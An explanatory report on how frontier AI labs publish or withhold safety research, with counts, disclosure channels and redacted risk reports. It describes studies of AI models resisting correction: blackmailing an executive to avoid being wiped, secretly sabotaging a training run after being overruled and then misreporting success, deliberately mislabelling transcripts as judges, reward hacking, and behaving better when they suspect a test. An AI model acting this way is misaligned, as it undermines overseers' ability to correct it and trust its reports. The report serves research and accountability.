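# Which kinds of safety work frontier AI labs publish and which they hold back

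## What counts as safety work and how it leaves a lab

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their safety work is the research, testing and engineering they do to understand and prevent serious harm from these models. Such harm could come from misuse, when someone uses a model for a dangerous purpose, from accidents, or from misalignment, when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

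Frontier AI labs publish a great deal of safety work. Much of it is interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, or threat-model demonstrations, which show experimentally that a feared behaviour such as deception can occur in a real model under stated conditions. Labs also write openly about evaluation methodology, the design of tests that measure what a model can do or tends to do. They publish much less about post-training, which follows a model's initial training on general text and shapes how it behaves and follows instructions. They also publish less about internal incidents (failures or misbehaviour in a lab's own testing, training or operations) and about how they build safeguards, the measures in or around a model that block or detect harmful use, such as a classifier that screens requests. Labs also publish less of their capability-adjacent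 findings, which are safety results that would also help someone build a more capable model or cause harm.

Observers give different reasons why labs hold back safety work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) suggested that publication could help competitors or foreign governments, that it could teach attackers how to beat a safety technique, and that sometimes nobody wants to write the paper. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) added that companies have an economic motive not to publicise findings that might hurt sales or bring on regulation. Different reasons may apply to different pieces of work, so it matters which piece a lab has held back, and which part of it.

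### Where the boundary falls

Both teams counted the safety papers that AI companies publish, but they defined safety work differently. Delaney and colleagues reviewed papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI dated January 2022 to July 2024 and counted only technical research on "safe AI development", which they define as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. They excluded work on reducing the risks of systems already released; technical tools for governance, such as protection against model theft; and efforts to make society more resilient, such as using AI to defend against cyberattacks.

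Strauss and colleagues counted research on products both before and after release. They would include a study of how often a chatbot already in use gives patients false medical information, while Delaney and colleagues would not. Their total is larger, 383 company papers against 80, partly because of this wider definition, though they also covered a longer period and two more companies, Meta and Microsoft. The choice of definition can strongly affect how open a lab appears. A company that published every experiment on its unreleased models, but nothing on how its products behave among customers, would look open under the narrow definition and secretive under the wide one.

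Both counts omit some public material. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. Strauss and colleagues also counted research blog posts, but not system cards, which labs issue with a model to report its tests and safeguards. No count of publications can measure the work that labs kept internal, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation could be significant.

The boundary between making a model safer and making it better is even less clear. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more useful and so more valuable. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the company's research into three areas: "capabilities", which makes models better at any sort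 of task; "alignment capabilities", which develops new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", which studies whether such training really works. Anthropic placed RLHF under alignment capabilities and argued that it was real safety research because later safety methods could not have existed without it. Critics can accept that history and still object that RLHF sped up the industry. The label matters in practice because Anthropic applies a different publishing rule to capabilities research.

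### The four layers of a piece of safety work

Even when everyone agrees that a project is safety work, there is often no yes-or-no answer to whether the lab published it. One example is inoculation prompting, a method for stopping models from cheating on tests. A model learning to write code earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of automatic checks. Some models learn to pass without solving the problem, for instance by writing a program that recognises the checks and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the cheating. They hope the model will connect cheating with that instruction rather than learn it as a general habit, so that it mostly stops cheating once they remove the instruction.

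The idea behind inoculation prompting can be described in a paragraph, while the experimental results show how well it worked in a stated setting, including where it failed. In a 2025 post on inoculation prompting, Anthropic cited concurrent work in which the technique reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reported that a good instruction may be hard to choose in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

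The production recipe is the exact data, rewards, settings and order of steps that a lab uses to train a released model. Here it would include the wording of the instruction, the share of training tasks that carry it, and any other measures against cheating that the lab uses alongside it. The operating record covers what happened afterwards, including how often the released model cheats on customers' tasks, whether engineers found a new form of cheating, and whether they ever had to abandon a training run because of it.

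A rival lab can try a method on its own models with only the idea and the result, but an outsider who wants to know whether a particular released model is safe needs the recipe and the record, which are harder to get. Strauss and colleagues list the data that only companies hold: logs of user interactions, safety incident reports, the datasets and algorithms used for fine-tuning, and internal evaluation metrics. Nearly all of this belongs to the recipe or the record.

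*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a real case in which a lab disclosed some layers of its work in detail and very little of others. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained an experimental version of Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then tried training data less like the test: conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This matched the best earlier result with 3 million tokens (small units of text) instead of roughly 85 million.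 The post includes the six-step procedure for producing these conversations. It also reports that the rate rose to 19% when the researchers omitted the last step, in which Claude rewrites its answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

Kutasov and colleagues disclosed their idea and its results unusually fully. They even revealed part of how Anthropic trained its released models, naming the two that were trained on scenarios resembling the test. But they also mentioned "a number of more prosaic improvements" to the data, training environments and rewards behind Anthropic's released models, without describing them. Readers therefore cannot work out how much of the progress in those models came from the published methods.

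### The channels

Research papers mostly contain ideas and results, and blogs present the same kinds of material in rougher form. OpenAI opened a blog for alignment research in December 2025 and compared it to a lab notebook. The first post, *Hello World*, describes the blog as a place for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", including work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Anthropic has a similar blog, and Google DeepMind's researchers post much of their informal work on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Internal rules mostly determine who clears a paper or post, and at Google DeepMind these rules include publication restrictions.

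System cards cover particular models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies three new models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. In its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (current version April 2025), OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying when it makes a major deployment. For models beyond the High threshold, it also promises information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety.

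A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff receives the fuller internal reports behind the card. The group makes recommendations on whether to launch a model, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A board committee can also delay a major release, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. The framework's clause on public disclosure, however, does not require any particular person or group to approve the card's text.

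A risk report is broader. It gives a lab's argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, the company issues one every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then approve it and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

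Labs also publish their safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet that law and the European Union's code of practice, with provisions on model reporting and incident response. These documents set out what a company intends to do, and its findings appear in the cards and reports.

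Post-mortems and securities filings come from outside the research tradition. A post-mortem is an account of something that went wrong, usually drafted by the people who dealt with it and cleared by managers and lawyers. It is the public format best suited to the operating record. Securities filings are written for investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to its business in a registration statement, which its top executives and most of its directors sign. Lawyers call a fact "material" if it would matter to a reasonable investor. In discussions of AI safety, withheld information is material if it would change an informed reader's conclusion about risk. A fact can easily meet one of these definitions but not the other.

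Finally, a lab can share work privately with outside testers, governments or other labs, including layers that no public document covers. For instance, Anthropic has said it will identify the most worrying specific routes to novel chemical and biological weapons and take its proposals for detecting and countering them to policymakers. The company chooses the private reviewers of its risk reports in consultation with its board, and the trust must approve the choice.

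### What the labs have said about publishing

In its 2018 Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. A safety finding that also bears on capabilities fits both expectations, and the Charter has no rule for choosing between them. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), which also circulated on LessWrong as *OpenAI's alignment plans*, commits the company to sharing alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so" but leaves OpenAI to decide when that is.

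In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it releases its safety research in a steady stream, which is not a promise to publish all of it.

Neither company has clearly replaced these positions. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in April, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role* described as the company's most prominent statement of intent since the Charter. They include a promise to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but they do not mention publishing research, and Altman did not withdraw the Charter. OpenAI's position on incidents is newer. Its *Public policy agenda*, from June 2026, backs state laws that emphasise public reporting of safety incidents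 and of evaluations for catastrophic risk.

The nearest thing Anthropic has to a current rule is the part of its scaling policy on redactions, which are passages a company removes from the public version of a document, whether or not it marks the gap. Anthropic lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redacting a risk report, and says the list is not exhaustive. Intellectual property here covers training methods and trade secrets. This is a commercial ground, and Anthropic did not include it in 2023 when it explained why it holds back capabilities research. The two texts deal with different things, so the difference does not prove that Anthropic changed its reasoning, but in 2026 it has more than one stated reason it could cite for keeping a training method private.

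### How outsiders learn about unpublished work

Nobody outside a lab can inspect the whole of what it has not published. There are four partial views.

Marked redactions are the most direct sign that a lab has withheld something. Anthropic has committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version of a risk report and says it will aim to justify each one briefly. OpenAI's framework lets the company summarise material as well as redact it, and a summary doesn't show readers where material was removed. Redactions show only that something is missing from a document the lab chose or was required to write, so they give no evidence of work that was never included in one.

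Outside reviewers can see more of Anthropic's risk reports than the public does. Under the company's policy, they are entitled to a version with only the cuts needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. They are asked to judge publicly whether the other redactions in the public version were reasonable and whether any was material to their disagreements with Anthropic. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the reports but cautions that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Reviewers can assess only the evidence the company supplies, and confidentiality duties prevent them from sharing the most sensitive parts.

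Staff accounts sometimes describe work that never appeared in a formal report. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, Bashkansky (2025) recalled joining OpenAI's alignment team in January 2025 and finding more safety research than expected, much of it too short or informal for the main blog and with no obvious place to be published. Such an account covers only what one person saw in one part of a company, and current employees have reasons to be tactful.

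Labs also disclose some information about their safety work after the fact. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In 2026 *Teaching Claude Why* reported that nearly all the training environments meant to make Claude 4 harmless had been plain chat, with no tools for the model to use. Later disclosure shows that a lab once held something back, but the lab usually chooses what to disclose and when, so these cases may differ from those that remain undisclosed.

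## The kinds of safety work that labs publish

Until the middle of 2024, safety papers from frontier labs were most often about how to train models, and hardly any demonstrated models misbehaving. Delaney and colleagues found this by categorising 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They went through the companies' websites by hand and ran a program over a public preprint server, looking for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best and used a language model as a check.

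Thirty-one papers (39%) were about enhancing human feedback, which covers RLHF and the methods that might replace it once models' answers become too difficult for people to judge. Nineteen (24%) were about interpretability. Ten (13%) dealt with robustness, meaning acceptable behaviour on strange or hostile inputs, and nine (11%) with safety evaluations. Only one paper (1%) was about "model organisms of misalignment", which are models that researchers build to misbehave in order to study the problem. Including the six papers on power-seeking and honesty, which are arguably related, would bring the total to seven out of 80.

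Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies' incentives to study model organisms, which are deliberately misaligned models, to grow much. Publicity about these models could alarm people, give lawmakers better evidence for regulation, and help show in court that a company knew its products might be unsafe. They named the area as one of three that might progress slowly without outside funding or effort. Nine months after they finished, Anthropic published a study in which its newest model blackmailed a fictional executive. Today's pattern is therefore recent, and a sensible analysis of corporate incentives did not predict it.

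The exact shares are uncertain. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team said the data missed about half of the company's interpretability output. He listed seven missing papers and posts, which would bring interpretability to 26 items against 31 for human feedback. He also thought the human-feedback category was very broad. One of the study's authors replied that both searches had missed most of the papers he listed, and that the team had let each company decide what to call a paper. Anthropic's website labelled an interpretability update as a paper, while Google DeepMind published similar material as blog posts. Conmy's corrections do not affect the figure for model organisms.

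### Later counts

Strauss and colleagues extended the count to March 2025 and compared companies with universities. Of 9,439 generative AI papers written since January 2020 at five companies and six American universities, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. This research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated mostly on two of the eight categories, alignment and testing and evaluation.

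Few of the companies' papers dealt with what happens once people use the models. Strauss and colleagues found that about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers touched on any of the high-stakes topics they searched for, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. They counted nine company papers on medical settings, eight on misinformation and six on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, crediting each institution only with its share of a paper's authors. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering in the whole database, which includes universities. The large chatbot companies all run moderation and filtering systems, so the small number of papers does not show that they do little work on them.

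Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an outlook, rooted in writing on existential risk, in which the danger lies in the model itself rather than the product around it. The role of commercial incentives is harder to assess because university researchers have no chatbot to protect, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same topics. Strauss and colleagues stress that these researchers lack the data. Perhaps they would publish more on these topics if they had it, while companies have the data but little wish to publish. A count of papers cannot confirm this, since it would look the same if both groups found other topics more interesting.

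The 4% is also a rough figure. The first step kept any paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "risk" or "testing". An OpenAI model then selected the relevant papers and assigned each to a single category. Strauss and colleagues identified papers on high-stakes topics by keywords alone. Their medical terms are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so a study of chatbots that give patients bad advice could be missed if its abstract used none of them. The model also classified several papers on flattery and persuasion as alignment, which makes work on products in use look scarcer in the category totals. The true share is probably higher than 4%, but it would have to be several times higher to change the overall conclusion.

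More recent figures show that the labs have kept publishing. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, counted safety publications relevant to extreme risks up to the end of May 2026. It extended a list that Zach Stein-Perlman had compiled. The list excludes capability research, model cards and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

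| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 34 | 38 | 20 |

At the pace of those five months, the three labs would publish 48 pieces in 2026. Anthropic accounted for most of the growth up to 2025, while Google DeepMind's yearly total fell from 13 to nine.

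These totals do not separate topics, but *How much of ML research is about AI safety* does, for papers by any author at the three main machine-learning conferences. It counts 2,328 safety papers since 2019, with Google DeepMind staff on 107, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Interpretability was the most common topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Training methods therefore remain a large part of open safety research, at least as ideas and results. Only five papers were about model organisms, partly because the count omits blogs and company reports, where some of the best-known demonstrations appeared.

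Omitting a single blog from a count can badly distort the trend. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* covered the main research pages of the same three labs up to 2025 and found a steady fall in the safety share of Anthropic's posts. A commenter pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's alignment blog, which hosts the post on inoculation prompting and many others. Another commenter objected that labs rarely publish research that improves their frontier models. If so, the safety share of a lab's publications is weak evidence of how it divides its effort.

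### Interpretability: tracing a model's steps

In 2024, Anthropic researchers led by Adly Templeton found "features" inside a medium-sized Claude model, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, including safety-relevant ones such as unsafe code, deception and power-seeking. Turning a feature up or down changed how the model behaved, and Delaney and colleagues used the study to illustrate what interpretability might do for safety. But a list of features shows only which concepts a model represents, not how the model combines them to reach an answer.

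Circuit tracing addresses that second problem. Anthropic published it in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, fast model that the company had released the previous autumn. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of Haiku's internal computation. It had about 30 million features, but only a few were active at any moment. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph showing how the active features fed into each other and then into the answer. They then suppressed or swapped some of the features in Haiku itself and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

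In one prompt, the researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California's, Haiku answered Sacramento. It had apparently identified the state first rather than just repeating a phrase from its training data. They also found that when Haiku wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyme words were active before it began the line, which is good evidence that it was planning ahead.

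Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. They published the mathematics, the failures and interactive versions of the graphs. Two months later, Anthropic released a software library for tracing circuits in small open models, including versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama.

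Anthropic did not release Haiku or the readable network that imitates it, and the papers do not explain how to train Haiku. Outsiders can repeat the method on a different model, but they have to take the findings about Haiku largely on trust. Rival labs could use the papers to study their own models, but would learn almost nothing about how to build Anthropic's.

### Demonstrations of misbehaviour

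*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model oversees a company's email and learns from it that an executive plans to wipe the model and is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder.

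The press soon reported the 96%, in headlines such as that of Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025). The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of protecting itself, so the figure is not an estimate of how often models blackmail people. They said they knew of no such case in real use. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that this was a test. The model may behave well when it thinks someone is watching, which would be much more worrying, or it may treat an obvious fiction as a fiction. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

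Anthropic released the code so that others could rerun the scenarios. The study explained little about what in the models' training had led to the behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why*, published about a year later, partly explained it for Claude.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI agent works on a fictional research project at the company that made it. The team plans to train away part of the model's ability to represent its own states. The agent objects, and the project lead overrules it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro then planted a file that let the training job finish normally without changing anything. Gemini reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

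Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these results as a ranking. They developed the scenario by testing versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they were more likely to find whatever made those models fail. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test.

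Another experiment in the same study was more awkward for Anthropic. Labs increasingly use models as judges to grade other models' behaviour, and these grades help determine what the other models learn. Lynch and colleagues gave a judge model transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would assist mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct label was "non-compliant". But Lynch and colleagues also told the judge in the prompt that the developer would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

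Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the other label would count against the behaviour, its error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both versions, so confusion about the task is unlikely to explain the errors. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, although it then mostly declined to give a label at all. Models from other developers had much lower error rates under the original prompt, between 1.1% and 14.4%, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

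Lynch and colleagues put every transcript online and printed much of the wording of their prompts, which is enough for others to check the result and try the same thing on another model. How often the judges in a lab's real training pipeline mislabel transcripts this way is separate information that belongs to the operating record.

OpenAI has published work in the same area, including 2026 research with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, on how models reason about evaluations (cited by Lynch and colleagues). OpenAI has also described how it monitors its own coding agents for misalignment. According to the Future of Life Institute, a frontier-class model reads the agents' full history, including their written reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to actions that may go against a user's intent or break the company's security rules. Delaney and colleagues had found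 no papers on "control", the study of how to prevent a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, but by 2026 OpenAI was describing a control system that it ran across all its standard internal coding agents. Labs usually say little about their safeguards, but here OpenAI disclosed at least the general idea.

By the institute's count, Google DeepMind published seven pieces in early 2026, two more than OpenAI. It has been less open about how its models should behave. When Lynch and colleagues assessed Gemini's sabotage, they used Anthropic's constitution for Claude as a reference point because Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini.

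### Evaluation methods: the case of Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the kind of experiment that researchers built by hand for *Agentic Misalignment*. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a plain-language description of a situation to explore. An auditor model turns this into a plan and talks to the model under test. The auditor plays the user, invents tools and their output, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception or flattery, and the researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

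In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Readers may well be suspicious of a company that comes first in a test it designed. But Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicates the comparison, and called the evaluation very provisional.

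In the transcripts, some models tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing when they had enough freedom and powerful enough tools. A few did this even when the employer was doing something harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that these models were following the pattern of a whistleblower story more than any consistent wish to prevent harm.

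Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes version 2, which added 70 seeds and tried to make the scenarios more believable. A classifier checked each message from the auditor and triggered a rewrite if it looked implausible, and the researchers revised the older seeds by hand. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which models noticed the test by a median of 47.3%. But the temptations also became less obvious, and some models missed them altogether, so part of the apparent good behaviour in the new version may be inattention. Anthropic published this problem along with the improvement.

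Anthropic later handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. It said the move would help others see the results as neutral and credible. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made the tool a major part of its own tests for sabotage.

Because Petri's code is public, outsiders have been able to test it. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used Petri 2.0 to compare ordinary small models with versions stripped of their safety behaviour. Petri's score for "concerning" conduct distinguished the two almost perfectly (above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding, since the difference between such models is large. *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026) gives more reason for caution. Researchers gave the auditor extra material,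 expecting it to find more misbehaviour, but access to a codebase sometimes made it find less, and transcripts of the model's past behaviour brought no convincing benefit. Two careful teams could therefore get different Petri scores for the same model because they set up the auditor differently.

Labs now also release misaligned models. Anthropic's *AuditBench* is a set of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, so that researchers can practise detecting them. The paper tests an auditing agent with 13 sets of tools and finds that some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent reach the right answer. Anthropic released the models, the agent and the test framework. Two years earlier, Delaney and colleagues had found only one lab paper on models of this kind.

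### Why labs can release this work

The most important reason is that this work reveals little about training. Anthropic ran its first Petri tests through a public interface, so a rival could have paid for access and produced much the same transcripts. Publishing them gave away very little. Circuit tracing does require access to a model's internals, but it explains how a finished model computes an answer. A competitor who wants to build a model needs the training data and settings, which labs have become more guarded about. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

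Delaney and colleagues described interpretability as relatively unproblematic to publish, but they also thought that understanding models better could make it easier to design more useful ones. An interpretability result that showed how to make a model markedly better at mathematics would be capability-adjacent, and a lab might treat it very differently from a graph of how a model answers a question about Dallas.

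It is also easier for a lab to publish work on an old model or another company's model. Circuit tracing fits this pattern fairly well, since by March 2025 Haiku was neither new nor Anthropic's best model. The demonstrations fit it less well. Claude Opus 4 was about a month old when Anthropic reported its 96% blackmail rate, and the mislabelling experiment produced its worst results on Anthropic's own recent models. Including rivals' models does make such findings easier to publish, because the lab can then present the problem as industry-wide. A company that reported blackmail only by its own model would invite an unfavourable comparison with its rivals. But Anthropic had already described the blackmail in the Claude 4 system card, before it had results from 16 models to compare.

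Reputation and recruitment are harder to measure. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability would do little to impress customers, who mostly never see it, but would impress the technical people labs want to hire. They also considered that Anthropic, which wrote 12 of the interpretability papers they counted, might simply care about the subject because of the company's history and values. Conmy's list of Google DeepMind papers missing from their count weakens that explanation, since it suggests that the interest was more widely shared than the count implied.

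Reputational concerns seemed to weigh against publishing demonstrations of misbehaviour, but Anthropic published them anyway. One possible reason is that the company presents itself as the safety-minded developer, so evidence that AI is dangerous supports its case as well as embarrassing it. Another is that outside researchers do much of this work. Anthropic developed Petri partly through its fellowship programme, and the 2026 follow-up's first author had worked on it as a fellow and now belongs to another organisation. Fellows need work they can show publicly, and projects that use only finished models let a lab bring them in without giving them access to its production training. No lab has given this as a reason for publishing, but it would help explain why so many published projects use only finished models.

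Evaluation tools also give labs influence over how others measure safety. Delaney and colleagues noted that companies may prefer to develop evaluations themselves to shape what regulators eventually require. This might be harmless, since labs know technical details that outsiders don't, but it might also produce tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. Publishing a tool makes such weak tests easier to detect, and handing it to a nonprofit makes them less likely.

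### When a test has to stay secret

The case for publishing is weakest for test questions. Anthropic has warned that evaluations can "contaminate" the training sets of new models. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, so a new model may be trained on published test questions, and perhaps on articles explaining the right answers. A model trained on many discussions of the Summit Bridge scenario may recognise it in a test and behave well only for that reason.

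A developer can also deliberately train on a public test or something close to it, as Anthropic's researchers did in an experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*. A better score on that test does not prove that the model would behave better elsewhere.

Petri partly avoids this problem because its auditor improvises a new conversation from each seed, so a model cannot simply memorise the questions. But the seeds are public, with over 170 in the current version according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and a developer could train a model on thousands of conversations generated from them. Publishing robustness research and tests for dangerous capabilities could also help an attacker.

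Anthropic keeps a separate set of tests for its own use. *Petri*, an online digest of the company's tool of the same name, describes the public version as a smaller one in the style of Anthropic's internal behavioural audit. Anthropic has said that the classifier in Petri 2.0 is similar in design to those in the internal tools it used for the system cards of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Outsiders can use the public seed instructions to compare different companies' models, but they cannot rerun the internal audit to check the scores in a Claude system card.

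## What redacted risk reports show about the work held back

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's internal audit, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has read a good deal about Claude that Anthropic kept from the public. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, usually in full, so it can compare them with the public versions and describe in general terms what is missing.

These reviews are the best direct evidence about withheld safety work, because METR's reviewers read the redacted passages and could say whether reading them changed their minds. Other readers usually learn little more than the subject of a redacted passage.

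### How METR judges a redaction

For the first of these reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions. METR was asked to describe the general nature and extent of the cuts (scope) and to say whether it accepted Anthropic's public reasons for them (justification). It was also asked whether the cuts reasonably weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency (balance), and whether anything removed bore on METR's disagreements with the report (materiality).

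The materiality test is narrower than it sounds because it covers only disagreements. If a removed passage had convinced METR that Anthropic was right, the passage would not bear on any disagreement, but readers who couldn't see it would have less reason to agree. METR has not applied the wording that strictly, and in 2025 it flagged redacted figures of this kind.

Anthropic checked each METR review before publication because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement. In 2025 the two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look for leaks of confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety, and Anthropic made no changes. For the early 2026 reviews, Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could say so if it did. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR said it hoped to remove. But Anthropic let METR say publicly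 that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one never appeared.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states more precise terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Without such disclosure, readers could not tell a weak argument from a strong one whose evidence had been redacted.

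### The first report on sabotage

The 2025 report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a misaligned model might take on its own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or hiding backdoors in code. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed that it was low.

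Anthropic's redactions were relatively small. They covered how it filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of its internal research. Most of this concerns how the models are made. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be fairly sure nothing had been removed elsewhere.

Anthropic said it redacted passages to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the passages fit these reasons and that publishing them would plausibly help competitors. It thought releasing any of them would have helped transparency or safety only marginally, or even harmed them.

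The only redactions that METR said were material to its assessment were details about how much more capable the newer models were. Anthropic's case depended partly on showing that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It supported this with an estimate of "effective compute", the amount of computation that would produce the same performance if the training algorithms had stayed the same. A rival could use such an estimate to learn how quickly Anthropic was improving its methods, and METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared the estimate with METR, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The public had to rely on METR's judgment of the estimate, even though METR could not directly verify it and had to trust Anthropic.

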